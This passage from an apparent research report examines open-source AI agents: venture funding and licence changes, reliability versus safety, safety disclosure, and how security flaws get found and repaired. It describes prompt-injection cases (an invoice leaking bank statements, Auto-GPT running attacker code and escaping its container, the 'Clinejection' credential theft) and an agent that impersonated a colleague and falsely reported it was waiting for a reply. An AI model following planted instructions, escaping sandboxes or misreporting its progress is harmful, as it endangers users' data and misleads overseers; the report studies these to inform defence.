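The top row is the closest Dmitrenko's data comes to isolating the effect of investment. Each project in it is controlled by a single company, yet all the affected ones had venture money. That favours the critics of investors, but eleven projects are very few and the zero may be wrong. Kula and colleagues list the database Couchbase among the users of the Business Source License, whereas Dmitrenko records no adverse event for it between 2018 and 2026. If he missed one, the comparison is weaker.

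The web server Caddy, probably another of the eleven, is also a difficult case. In September 2017 its maintainer began requiring businesses to pay for the official ready-to-run version, then dropped the requirement in 2019. Dmitrenko treats this as an attempt that failed before taking effect, so he doesn't count it as an adverse event. But it shows that a developer can feel pressure to charge for free software even without venture investors.

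### What foundations could and could not prevent

The sample in the table's bottom row is too small to support much of a conclusion about venture money, but two cases show what foundation ownership does. NATS is a system that passes messages between programs. Its main company, Synadia, had given it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. In April 2025 Synadia tried to take NATS back and put it under the restrictive Business Source License. Companies that donate a project are supposed to hand over its trademark too, but Synadia still held the NATS registrations. After several weeks of dispute, it agreed to assign them to the Linux Foundation. NATS remained open source, and Synadia could sell a separate product under the Business Source License.

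The same foundation did not prevent a different change at Linkerd, which manages the traffic between programs on a network. Buoyant, a venture-backed company, employed all of Linkerd's core developers. In February 2024 it stopped publishing stable releases, the tested versions that most businesses install, as part of the free project. Users who wanted them had to get Buoyant's commercial edition. The code stayed open, so Buoyant did not break the foundation's rules.

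Linkerd is relevant to safety because a right to the code is less useful if nobody tests and packages it. Buoyant made its edition free for companies with fewer than 50 employees, but larger companies had to pay, test and package the code themselves, or run a less thoroughly tested version. To prevent this, a foundation would need maintainers from more than one employer. Dmitrenko recommends checking who employs a component's maintainers before choosing it, even when a foundation owns the name.

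When a foundation owns an open-source project, a company under commercial pressure may restrict its own software instead, as happened with Apache Kafka, a widely used system for moving data. LinkedIn gave Kafka to the Apache Software Foundation in 2011, and Kafka's creators later founded Confluent to make money from it. In December 2018 Confluent restricted the licence of several tools it owned, but it could not do the same to Kafka because the foundation controlled the project.

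### How far the figures reach

Dmitrenko discloses most of his study's weaknesses. His sample wasn't random, since he took projects from a popularity ranking, a foundation's own list and a guide for practitioners, then added six by hand. He chose two of the six, Mem0 and Zep (another memory program), partly because they'd had adverse events. Choosing projects for their outcome inflates the rate, though not by much here. If both belong among the 50 venture-backed projects, removing them leaves 21 affected out of 48, or 44%.

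The other selection problem is probably larger, and is likely to make the foundation projects look more stable than they were. Popularity rankings leave out projects that nobody uses any more, so the count misses volunteer and foundation projects that were quietly abandoned. A volunteer who gives up may also go unnoticed, whereas angry articles follow when a venture-backed company changes its licence.

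Dmitrenko counts four cases as adverse events that none of the five situations in his definition clearly covers. Three companies introduced a paid edition with extra features while the free edition still worked, and one released a new program under a restrictive licence. AutoGPT did something very similar to that last company when it put its platform under PolyForm Shield without changing the licence on its older code. A reader who considers this a reasonable way to fund new work would count fewer adverse events than Dmitrenko does.

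The count also doesn't measure how long the harm lasted. The data companies Elastic and Redis both restricted their licences and later added an open-source option again, but Dmitrenko still counts the original restrictions. In three of the largest cases, including the fork of Terraform, developers had a foundation-backed alternative running within months. Users who could switch to a fork probably suffered less than Mem0 users who had built on the graph feature.

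Agents are also a small part of the sample. Cloud providers want to sell hosted databases because many businesses will pay somebody to run them. AutoGPT's licence shows that at least one agent company expects similar competition, but an agent that runs on a laptop may never face it. The 46% rate describes Dmitrenko's data-infrastructure projects and is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a funded agent will change its licence.

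Dmitrenko didn't measure safety, which is the most important limit on applying his figures to it. He didn't count flaws, accidents or security staff, or track repair times. A company could restrict its licence and spend the extra revenue on better engineers, or keep everything open and ignore reports from researchers. His figures give good reason to expect that a venture-backed company with sole control of a project may later offer less for free, but they don't show whether the agent becomes more dangerous when that happens.

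### Evidence that funding caused a change

Dmitrenko acknowledges that the connection could run the other way. A popular database might have attracted both an investor and a competing cloud provider, and changed its licence because of the competitor. He also classified each project by its main funding source when he added it to his catalogue, or over the whole period, rather than immediately before the change. A study would need the dates of each funding round and each change to show that the money came first.

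Funding may not be the cause even when a project restricts its licence after receiving it. AutoGPT chose the restrictive licence eleven months after announcing Redpoint's investment, but in those months the technology changed and other companies entered the market. A convincing study would compare similar funded and unfunded projects over the same period. The best unfunded projects to include would be those that investors or an accelerator narrowly rejected, because they should resemble the ones narrowly accepted. If the funded projects then restricted their code more often, popularity and fashion would be much weaker explanations.

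The study would also need to distinguish investor pressure from other reasons for wanting revenue. Caddy's maintainer, for example, wanted to charge businesses but had no venture fund to satisfy. The study should compare venture-backed companies with companies of a similar size that fund themselves through sales. If both change their licences at the same rate, the cause is probably the need to pay salaries. If the venture-backed companies change theirs more often or sooner, that suggests the growth target is a cause.

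Internal records could settle individual cases. Richards described the new licence as a way to share code while maintaining a sustainable business, and he didn't mention Redpoint. Board minutes might show that investors asked for the restriction, that the founders proposed it, or that everyone had expected it from the start. An early plan to release the platform under the MIT License, followed by an objection from the board, would be strong evidence that the investment changed the outcome.

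To connect venture funding with safety, researchers would have to collect the same data on each project before and after each funding round. They could count the people who spend most of their time on security, compare how long free users and paying customers wait for a fix, and check whether new versions require the user's permission more or less often by default. They would also have to allow for changes in each project's popularity.

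## Whether the demand for reliable agents also produces safe ones

Silen Naihin said in October 2023 that a commercial agent must succeed 100% of the time, though the open-source agents his team was testing finished only about half of their tasks. If businesses won't pay for an agent that succeeds 99% of the time, developers who want their money have a strong reason to eliminate mistakes. Whether this also makes users safer depends on how many of the mistakes that lose contracts also cause harm.

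### How small errors add up

Naihin didn't make clear whether he meant 99% of tasks or 99% of the steps within a task. An agent that answers 200 emails a week and gets 99% right still sends two bad ones. If the figure applies to steps, the result is much worse.

Suppose a task takes n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, regardless of whether it got the others right. The chance that it gets every step right is then pⁿ.

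| Steps in the task | 99% success per step | 99.9% success per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% |

One instruction can send an agent through hundreds of steps, so the bottom row is plausible. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that with a 99% success rate per step, the chance of a flawless run drops below half at 69 steps. At 99.9%, it takes 693 steps. This is why developers work so hard for gains that look trivial. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests with short tasks hide this effect and make progress look slower than it is.

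### What the independence assumption hides

Real agents can recover from errors. If a command fails, the error message goes back into the prompt and the model can try something else. Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect of recovery with invented numbers. Each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an existing error has a 5% chance per step of causing an irreversible failure. If the agent never corrects itself, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of correcting an existing error at each step, about 60% do. A developer might therefore gain more from catching errors than from preventing them.

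Errors can also lead to more errors. SWE-agent, a programming agent running on GPT-4, eventually got 90.5% of its edits to work, but only 57.2% after an edit had failed. Difficult tasks could explain some of that gap, since they cause both the first failure and the next. Sinha and colleagues provide better evidence, because they put wrong answers into a model's history and found that it then made more mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning at length before answering reduced it.

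Tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks of 50 steps each, does 98 of them perfectly, and gets half the steps wrong in the other two. It has got 99% of all steps right and completed 98 tasks, while the formula predicts about 61. A customer who can identify the two bad tasks can give them to a person and trust the agent with the rest.

Researchers still disagree about whether the risk of failure changes during a task. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed a rough model in which the failure rate is constant, so doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks would complete 64% of two-hour ones. In 2026 Ord concluded instead that the failure rate falls as a task goes on.

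*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the success curves used in this debate can't resolve it. Agents fail nearly all the hard long tasks, so their successes on long tasks come mostly from easy ones. This flattens the curve even if the risk stays constant within each task. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative, and Zhao reanalysed a collection of them from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. Under assumptions the data can't verify, the runs of five leading models in an earlier set of results are evidence against a falling risk. In a later set, the answer depends on how METR estimated the time a human would need.

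The formula also counts every error equally, so a failed web search counts as much as an email to the wrong client, although only the email can lose a contract.

### AutoGPT's benchmark

The Auto-GPT team had built a benchmark to judge volunteers' changes automatically, and it ran this benchmark on several open-source agents. During August 2023, the success rate rose from about 35% to about 55%. Naihin told his audience that he wouldn't put the graph of these results in a research paper because they were "very noisy".

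The rise covered one month and several different agents, and it came before the team announced Redpoint's investment, so it is poor evidence of what the money achieved. But the benchmark could influence how the team changed the code. If a change let the agent search a user's whole disk instead of one folder, the agent might well finish more tasks and raise the score. Unless somebody had written a test for the extra access, the team would have counted the change as an improvement.

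### How reliable agents are in 2026

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model worked through 165 research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made some tools fail and changed the format of the data.

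They define reliability more broadly than Naihin did, as the average of three scores. Robustness measures how well an agent copes with changes like these, and predictability measures whether its stated confidence matches its results. Consistency partly measures whether repeated runs end the same way. For that part, each task scores (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so a high score doesn't guarantee that an agent completes any tasks.

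Over the 24 months, overall reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on GAIA, although the newer models solved many more tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Rabanser and colleagues score safety as 1 minus the product of two numbers: the share of tasks on which an agent breaks a rule and the average severity of the violations. They keep this score out of the overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would otherwise look good. On the customer-service tasks, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

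Safety in this sense improved noticeably, while overall reliability improved only a little. This seems to count against the idea that making agents more reliable also makes them safer, although customers may have pushed for both. The safety result is based on 26 tasks, and another language model judged what counted as a violation. The study also left out deliberate attacks.

Companies that want an agent to process refunds may learn more from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026). The team, from Microsoft and several universities, built 507 simulated office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and had each model attempt every task 20 times.

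| Model | Average success on one attempt | Tasks completed on all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 had the best average of the models tested, but it could be relied on for fewer than half of the tasks. If all the tasks had been equally hard and every attempt independent, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them 20 times in a row, but it did some tasks dependably and others rarely or never. Qwen3.8-27B, by contrast, completed 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time, which makes it hard to know when to trust it.

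There is also evidence that better models are more consistent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) had two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, find the causes of faults in computer systems, with three attempts at each case. Luna solved 32–36% of cases on some attempts but not others, compared with 7–8% for Sol. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be consistent, but they expect agents to remain far from perfect for the foreseeable future, partly because researchers keep writing harder tests.

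Many comparisons between agents are also less certain than they look. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes variation between attempts at the same task, differences between tasks, and uncertainty in the final score. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, one programming agent running on Luna scored 62%, 69% and 76% on three runs through the same cases. A developer who tested it once before a change and once after could easily mistake this variation for an improvement.

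### When a reliability failure is also a safety failure

In Naihin's example of the deleted JSON files, the agent caused harm by doing its job badly. A customer who wants such a job done reliably is also asking for a safer agent.

Wang and colleagues describe a stranger example from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored, then download it and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator and renamed its account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else, and for the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply. It never downloaded the code or restored the account's name.

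Wang and colleagues used a language model to examine 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. A harness that made the agent check its beliefs against such evidence could prevent some failed tasks and some damage.

The harness can also cause the failure. In 26 of 58 failed runs of a system called Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The developers of an open-source harness can fix that without the model provider's help.

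How much safety customers get in these cases depends on what they count as success. Li and colleagues mark an attempt as failed if the agent makes any unwanted change to the records, even if it also makes the right one. A business that tests this way would reject an agent that issues the correct refund but also changes another customer's address, while a business that only checks whether the refund arrived would accept it.

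### When a perfectly reliable agent is still unsafe

With prompt injection, however, an agent can complete its task and obey an attacker in the same run. For example, an agent that enters suppliers' invoices into an accounting system might receive an invoice containing hidden instructions to send last month's bank statements to an outside address. It could send the statements and then enter the invoice correctly. If this happened with a hundred invoices, the agent would have a 100% completion rate despite leaking bank statements a hundred times.

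A customer might not notice for months that an agent follows hidden instructions planted by an attacker. A benchmark without attacks gives the same score to an agent that resists all such instructions and one that follows them all, so researchers have to test for attacks separately. AgentDojo combines 97 ordinary tasks with 629 security cases. InjecAgent, another test, found that 24% of its attacks succeeded against an agent running on GPT-4. GPT-4 is now an old model, and Wang and colleagues stress that such figures depend heavily on the kind of attack.

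It seems plausible that an agent that is better at following its user's instructions will also be better at following an attacker's. A prompt injection works only if the model accepts the planted text as an instruction and the agent then carries it out. Suppose an agent accepts 40% of planted instructions and completes half of those, so 20% of attacks succeed. A new version completes 95% of whatever it attempts. If it still accepts 40% of planted instructions, 38% of attacks now succeed. To get back to 20%, it would have to accept no more than about 21% of them.

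A more reliable agent is therefore more dangerous when an attacker controls it, unless it also gets better at recognising whose instructions to follow. Better models may well do that. They might recognise that text inside an invoice has no authority, and developers can train them on examples. But an agent can complete more tasks without getting better at this. Rabanser and colleagues tested a related weakness, whether users could talk customer-service agents out of company policy. Violation rates fell, but that doesn't show whether the agents also became better at resisting injections.

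Customers can create pressure here too, but only if they know about the risk and test for it, or if a public attack frightens them. This pressure is less dependable than the pressure to prevent wrong emails, which customers discover by themselves.

### When safety gets in the way

Wang and colleagues note that stopping a task can keep it safe but leaves it unfinished. An agent that refuses to open a suspicious invoice may be behaving well, but the invoice remains unpaid. Approval prompts also reduce the time an agent saves. If a fifty-step job asks for permission ten times and each answer takes thirty seconds, a person has to spend five minutes on work the company hoped to automate. Network blocks and read-only settings rule out some tasks altogether. Developers competing for customers will be tempted to loosen these defaults.

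Companies differ in when their agents ask the user for confirmation. Staufer, Feng and colleagues found in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that command-line agents asked for explicit confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files. Some browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as payments. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, carried on by itself once the user had started it.

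Human approval can make an agent both more reliable and safer. A person who reads an email before it goes out can save a contract as well as protect the client's data. The main drawbacks are delay and labour costs. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review for 39.2% of its work and the other for 29.6%. They also cite an experiment in which 36 people supervised a programming agent. The participants felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for specific evidence. If an approval prompt leads to that kind of review, it delays the work and gives the customer little protection.

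### What agent companies disclose about safety

Staufer and colleagues collected public information on the origins, abilities and safety of 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. They chose the agents from 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to be publicly available, usable without programming, suited to general tasks and able to act with some autonomy. It also needed wide public interest or a prominent developer, such as a company worth at least $1 billion.

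Seven of the researchers divided 45 fields among themselves, and each filled in their fields for every agent, making 1,350 entries in total. A colleague checked each entry, and the team discussed and resolved the 37 discrepancies this turned up. The researchers read documents and tried demonstrations but didn't run their own safety tests. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% responded, and only four of the 30 made substantive comments.

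Eight of the fields concern safety, which makes 240 safety entries for the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these entries (56%). They found no results from the company's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. They could document outside testing for only three agents, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* counts 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, of which only four had published safety evaluations of the agent itself.

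Leon Staufer, the project's lead author, thinks many companies test the underlying model but say little about what they have built around it. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, he argues that an agent's planning, tools, memory and rules also produce behaviour that matters for safety. In an open-source agent, much of this is in the harness, which the agent's own developers are responsible for.

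Staufer and colleagues identify seven agents whose developers publish the harness. Two of them, ByteDance's Agent TARS and Alibaba's MobileAgent, come from Chinese companies. The others are OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, Browser Use, WRITER's Action Agent and the agents built with n8n.

At most six of these seven agents are strictly open source, because n8n's licence restricts some commercial uses. Companies develop all seven. AutoGPT isn't in the Index, and OpenClaw took its name only after the cutoff date. The Index therefore can't show whether commercial agents are safer than those written by volunteers.

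The seven also differ greatly. Codex has had outside testing and has its own published safety report. The researchers found no documented way to stop a running task in n8n or Alibaba's agent, and no way for users to step in while Browser Use's agent was working. Publishing the code evidently doesn't commit a company to any particular safety standard.

### Missing disclosure and missing safety work

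A blank entry in the Index doesn't prove that a company did nothing. The researchers wrote "None found" when they saw no public information and "None" only when they could confirm that something didn't exist. A company might test its agent thoroughly and keep the results private for fear of helping attackers, or show them only to large customers.

The figure of 135 shows fairly well how little outsiders can learn, but it is a poor estimate of how much safety work is missing. One of the eight safety fields lists known incidents, and the researchers found incidents or reported concerns for eight agents. That field may be blank for the other 22 simply because nobody has reported a problem. Another field records benchmark results, which mostly measured what the agents could do.

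Outsiders can fill some of the gaps themselves when an agent is open source. If the documentation doesn't mention a sandbox, a programmer can look for one in the code and try to break out of it. But the programmer can't learn from the code whether the company paid for an outside test, or what the testers found.

Disclosure doesn't prove that a protection works, either. Codex is among the best-documented agents in the Index, but its sandbox still had the flaw that let the model set the sandbox's boundary.

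### What business customers ask for

The most direct evidence about priorities comes from people who build agents for use at work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) found that 38% of practitioners put core technical performance first, a category that includes reliability. Only 17% chose compliance (meeting legal and industry rules), and 3% chose governance. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) reports that the study included 306 survey responses and 20 detailed cases. The respondents were developers, so their answers only indirectly show what buyers want.

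The same study describes how teams use unreliable agents. Some let the agent read a system and report faults to an engineer, but not change anything. Others test its changes in a sandbox first, or give it only the permissions its user has. In 68% of cases, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. By the formula, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes ten steps without error about 90% of the time, and fifty steps about 61% of the time.

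These limits also protect against attackers. An agent that can't send email can't leak bank statements by email, whatever a malicious invoice tells it to do. Demand for reliability has therefore produced some safety indirectly, because companies restrict agents they don't trust to work properly. But the protection may not last. If the next version makes fewer mistakes, a company might let it run for a hundred steps and send its own messages, which would let it do more harm when somebody tricks it. Rabanser and colleagues recommend demanding more reliability as an agent gets more autonomy. The invoice example suggests buyers should also demand more resistance to attacks.

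Corporate buyers also seem to want certificates. Staufer and colleagues found at least one documented compliance standard for 25 of the 30 agents, such as SOC 2, under which an auditor reports on how a company protects its customers' data. HubSpot lists several standards for its Breeze agents and names a firm that tested the product by trying to break into it, but it doesn't publish the method or the results. An audit such as SOC 2 can show that a vendor controls its employees' access to customer records, but not whether the agent will follow instructions in a stranger's email.

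Safety information was missing for 66% of entries on agents for businesses, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. If business customers insisted on public evidence of safety, the agents made for them should have the fewest gaps. Vendors may share more in private, and none of these studies examined purchase contracts. But the public record suggests that vendors have found it worthwhile to publish certificates and haven't yet needed to publish tests of the agent itself.

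### What would settle the question

Researchers could test this directly on open-source agents because their old versions remain available. They could take every major release of one agent from a two-year period and run them all with the same model, so that any difference came from the harness. For each release, they would record how many tasks it completed on all 20 attempts, how often it changed something it shouldn't have, and how many prompt injections succeeded. If all three improved together, that would support the AutoGPT team's view. If completion improved but injections succeeded as often as before, that would suggest that demand for reliable agents doesn't reduce that danger.

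They should also record the default settings of each release. Users would probably want to know if an agent completes more tasks because it stopped asking for permission.

Even a clear improvement in safety wouldn't show that customers caused it. Developers might have responded to a researcher's report or to an embarrassing attack on a competitor. Contracts and sales records would help, especially if they showed that a buyer had refused to sign until the company fixed a particular weakness. Researchers could also offer purchasing managers two agents that complete the same share of tasks and see how much more they would pay for one that is much harder to hijack.

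## Who finds security flaws in agent projects and who repairs them

Making an insecure agent safer requires several kinds of work. People have to find a flaw, judge whether the report is correct and how urgent it is, and then repair the code. If the same kind of mistake keeps coming back, someone has to redesign the part of the program that causes it. Someone also chooses the default settings, which limit how much harm the next unknown flaw can do.

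Finding security flaws and repairing them attract different people and different funding. Anyone can look for flaws in open-source code without permission, and the finder may earn a bounty, a reputation or new clients. Judging a report and accepting a repair take a core developer's time, which is often unpaid. A redesign, such as the shared sender check that researchers recommended for OpenClaw, can take weeks and brings less attention. A funder can easily pay for one of these jobs while another goes undone.

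### Auto-GPT before the investment

The security firm Positive Security examined Auto-GPT in June 2023, when it had more than 300 contributors but no company behind it. The firm's *Hacking Auto-GPT and escaping its docker container* (2023) describes five flaws. The most basic was prompt injection. If a user asked for a summary of a web page, hidden text there could make the agent run an attacker's code. Other flaws could help the attacker get the user's approval or let the code escape its sandbox or container.

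| Flaw | Reported | Repair merged | Status in June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent obeys planted text and runs code | 14 June | None | Affected all versions |
| Planted text can imitate the program's own messages | 14 June | 27 June | Fixed in 0.4.3 |
| Code can escape its container in some installations | 14 June | 26 June | Fixed in 0.4.3 |
| Code can escape the sandbox when Auto-GPT runs directly on a computer | 20 June | 21 June | Fixed in 0.4.3 |
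| Agent can get around a list of forbidden commands | 20 June | None | Affected all versions, but the feature was off by default |

The project confirmed the same day that it had received the report. It released version 0.4.3 two weeks later, on 28 June, and Positive Security published its findings the next day. The formal security advisories followed on 10 July, so anyone relying on them would have learned of the flaws twelve days after the repair.

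The developers introduced one of the five flaws after Positive Security sent its first report. On 19 June they released two versions with a new command for running code. According to OSV's *Python code execution sandbox escape in non-docker version in Auto-GPT* (2023), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, that command didn't properly check the name of the file it was writing. The developers repaired the flaw within a day of hearing about it, but they had introduced it while still working on a report about a similar sandbox escape. This happened four months before the team announced its investment, so volunteers can rush out features too.

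Positive Security, an outside firm, spent about a week finding the flaws and doesn't say whether anyone paid for the work. Security firms often publish research like this to attract clients, which may be enough to explain why it did the work. The maintainers and the firm assessed the reports together in a security channel that the project set up on its Discord chat server six days after the first report.

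It is less clear who wrote the repairs. OSV's *Docker escape in Auto-GPT when running from docker-compose.yml included in git repo* (2023) links to the pull request (a proposed code change) that fixed the container flaw, but neither it nor Positive Security names the person who wrote the fix. A core developer must have accepted it, but a contributor could have written it. The company wasn't founded until July, so it can't have been paying anyone's salary, although some of the people involved may have received donations or had an employer who let them work on the project.

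Nobody redesigned the part of Auto-GPT that made it follow instructions planted in the text it read. Simon Willison had proposed splitting an agent between two models, so that the one reading untrusted text can't use tools. Positive Security thought this couldn't work for Auto-GPT, because the program was designed so that the result of one action would influence the next. The later platform from Auto-GPT's company uses fixed steps, which should leave fewer decisions for planted instructions to influence, though the company didn't promote them as an answer to prompt injection.

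Auto-GPT's default settings already gave some protection. They required the user to approve each command and blocked the most powerful commands unless the user enabled them. Positive Security criticized the approval prompts because they left the user responsible for spotting malicious code. Users could also approve a batch of commands in advance or turn the prompts off.

In November 2023, after the investment, Silen Naihin and other members of the team published a paper with outside academics on how to test agents safely.

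### Cline's unanswered report

Cline is a venture-funded startup that makes an open-source programming agent, which it says has been installed 5 million times. Its security web page mentioned SOC 2 compliance and gave an address for reporting flaws. On paper, Cline was much better prepared to handle a vulnerability report than Auto-GPT had been.

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an AI agent to their GitHub page to save work by reading and answering users' problem reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent would follow instructions hidden in the report's title. The security researcher Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* (2026) that an attacker could use this to steal the credentials Cline used to publish new versions, and then send malware to its users.

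Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private form and by email. He wrote to one of Cline's developers a week later, sent a message to the chief executive on 18 January, and emailed the company again on 7 February. He received only a ticket number in reply, and he published his findings on 9 February.

Cline removed the vulnerable agent within 30 minutes, according to an account in the company's voice reposted on skybrian-links. It had left the report unaddressed for 39 days before that. Since Cline could start the repair so quickly, a shortage of programmers can't have been the main problem. Apparently nobody had the job of reading security reports, or whoever had it wasn't doing it. Cline later told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable" and promised to handle future reports promptly.

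The company also had to replace the credentials an attacker might have taken. On 10 February, an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to have working ones. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced them all, but its staff had deleted the wrong one. On 17 February, an intruder used a credential that still worked to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program, which also installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. OpenClaw isn't malware and the rest of the release was unchanged, so the damage was small. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later.

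Once the flaw was public, Cline's staff removed the agent from the GitHub page and stopped the publishing process from reusing stored files that an attacker could tamper with. GitLab's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) adds that Cline now publishes the command-line program through a system that verifies where each release came from, instead of relying on a stored password-like token. Khan had also recommended changing the defaults so that any such agent gets only the few tools it needs.

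Khan's own testing may have contributed to the intrusion. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* claims that the intruder found his public test repository and took Cline's credentials on 27 January, while Khan was still waiting for a reply from Cline. Khan noticed suspicious failures in Cline's publishing process between 31 January and 3 February. According to the AI Incident Database, he said he tested only on a copy of Cline's repository. If the claim about the intruder is correct, the intruder had thirteen days before Khan told the public, and an earlier answer from Cline would have prevented the theft.

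Other outsiders found flaws in Cline. Mindgard's *Cline Bot AI Coding Agent Code Execution via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a flaw that the security firm reported on 27 August 2025 and published 83 days later. Instructions planted in a project's files could make Cline run commands without the user's approval. Neither Mindgard's timeline nor Khan's account mentions a bounty.

Auto-GPT, which had no company behind it, released its repairs in two weeks, while Cline, a funded company, didn't begin until its flaw was public. These two cases don't show that funding slows repairs. Auto-GPT was getting extraordinary attention in June 2023, which gave its developers a strong reason to read their messages. Cline's flaw was in its publishing process, not in the program people ran on their computers, and different people may have maintained the two. But the Cline case does show that investment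 and a compliance certificate don't guarantee that anybody will open a report.

### How long repairs take

Agents often get their tools from MCP servers, programs that follow a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. One server might let an agent search a database, and another might let it convert web pages into plain text. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collects 53 publicly reported flaws in 45 open-source servers. The flaws came from a February 2026 search of the American government's vulnerability database and from the advisories and problem reports of 100 popular server projects.

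They sorted the developers' reactions into four categories taken from earlier research:

| Reaction | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-priority repair | 33 | 62.3% |
| Low-priority repair | 8 | 15.1% |
| Reply but no repair | 9 | 17.0% |
| No response | 3 | 5.7% |

Repairs took 37.3 days on average, not counting the flaws that were still unrepaired. Those had been public for an average of 92.3 days when data collection ended. If these averages cover all 41 repaired flaws and all 12 unrepaired ones, the overall average was already about 50 days and would keep rising until the remaining flaws were repaired.

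Shi and colleagues count repair time from the day a flaw first becomes public. By that rule, Cline took half an hour. Khan's 39 days of waiting would not count, because his report was private until 9 February. If a project repaired a flaw before anyone published it, the repair would also seem almost instantaneous, even if it took a year. The 37.3-day figure is therefore a poor guide to how projects treat people who report flaws privately, as most projects ask them to.

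The repairs changed an average of 203.6 lines of code in more than three files, but four of the 41 repaired flaws were still exploitable. For example, a contributor to a server called Markdownify changed it to refuse web addresses on private networks, and a user then pointed out that an attacker could still get around the new check. Outsiders can therefore help by checking repairs as well as by reporting flaws, provided that someone in the project pays attention to what they report.

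Developers removed the risky feature or isolated it from the rest of the system in only five of the 41 cases. In the others, they rewrote the code more securely or filtered its input, and some of those changes may have amounted to a redesign. Most flaws in the sample had the same general cause, untrusted input reaching a sensitive operation such as running a command, but developers seem to have dealt with it one server at a time.

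Shi and colleagues built SpellSmith, a program that someone who runs an agent could use without waiting for the server's developer to fix a flaw. It adds security warnings to the tool descriptions that the model reads and makes the model reconsider each request before sending it. In tests with 792 malicious prompts on GPT-4o, it reduced the share of successful attacks from 56.61% to 0.04%. But the flaw stays in the code, and Shi and colleagues ran the tests themselves on a single model that is now old.

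Large software companies don't necessarily repair flaws faster. In *SoK*, a preprint about AI and software flaws, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to software vendors. The median time from private report to released repair was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The Zero Day Initiative gives vendors 120 days, so many may be working to that deadline. For outsiders' reports about Google's Chrome browser, the median was between 36 and 45 days in 2026. Neither figure is comparable with the 37.3 days for MCP servers, which is measured from a different starting point.

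### Projects with no recorded repairs

In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues looked for signs of security work in 52 open-source language-model projects. Only nine (17.3%) had accepted a pull request that dealt with a vulnerability. They aren't agent projects, since they publish the code behind models, but they depend on many of the same software packages.

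The researchers found candidates by searching for words such as "security" and "attack", then read 914 accepted pull requests and kept 100. A project whose core developers added repairs directly to the official code without a pull request could therefore look inactive. Some of the other 43 projects may also have had no serious flaws to repair. Still, about three quarters of the projects that listed their packages included at least one package version with a known vulnerability, so many of them did have something to repair.

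Of the 100 pull requests, 79 only moved the project to a newer version of a package, whose maintainers had already done the demanding work. Most of the 100 added one line and deleted one. Half of the upgrades came within 11 days of the new version's release, but one took 502 days.

The popular projects had far more of these pull requests than the obscure ones. Liu and colleagues didn't record funding or employers, so their figures can't separate the effects of money from those of popularity.

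### When AI agents write the reports

Popular open-source projects used to receive two or three security reports a week, and some now get hundreds at once, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation says in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*. People can set an agent such as OpenClaw to search code for flaws and report whatever it finds, and many of them can't answer a maintainer's questions about the findings.

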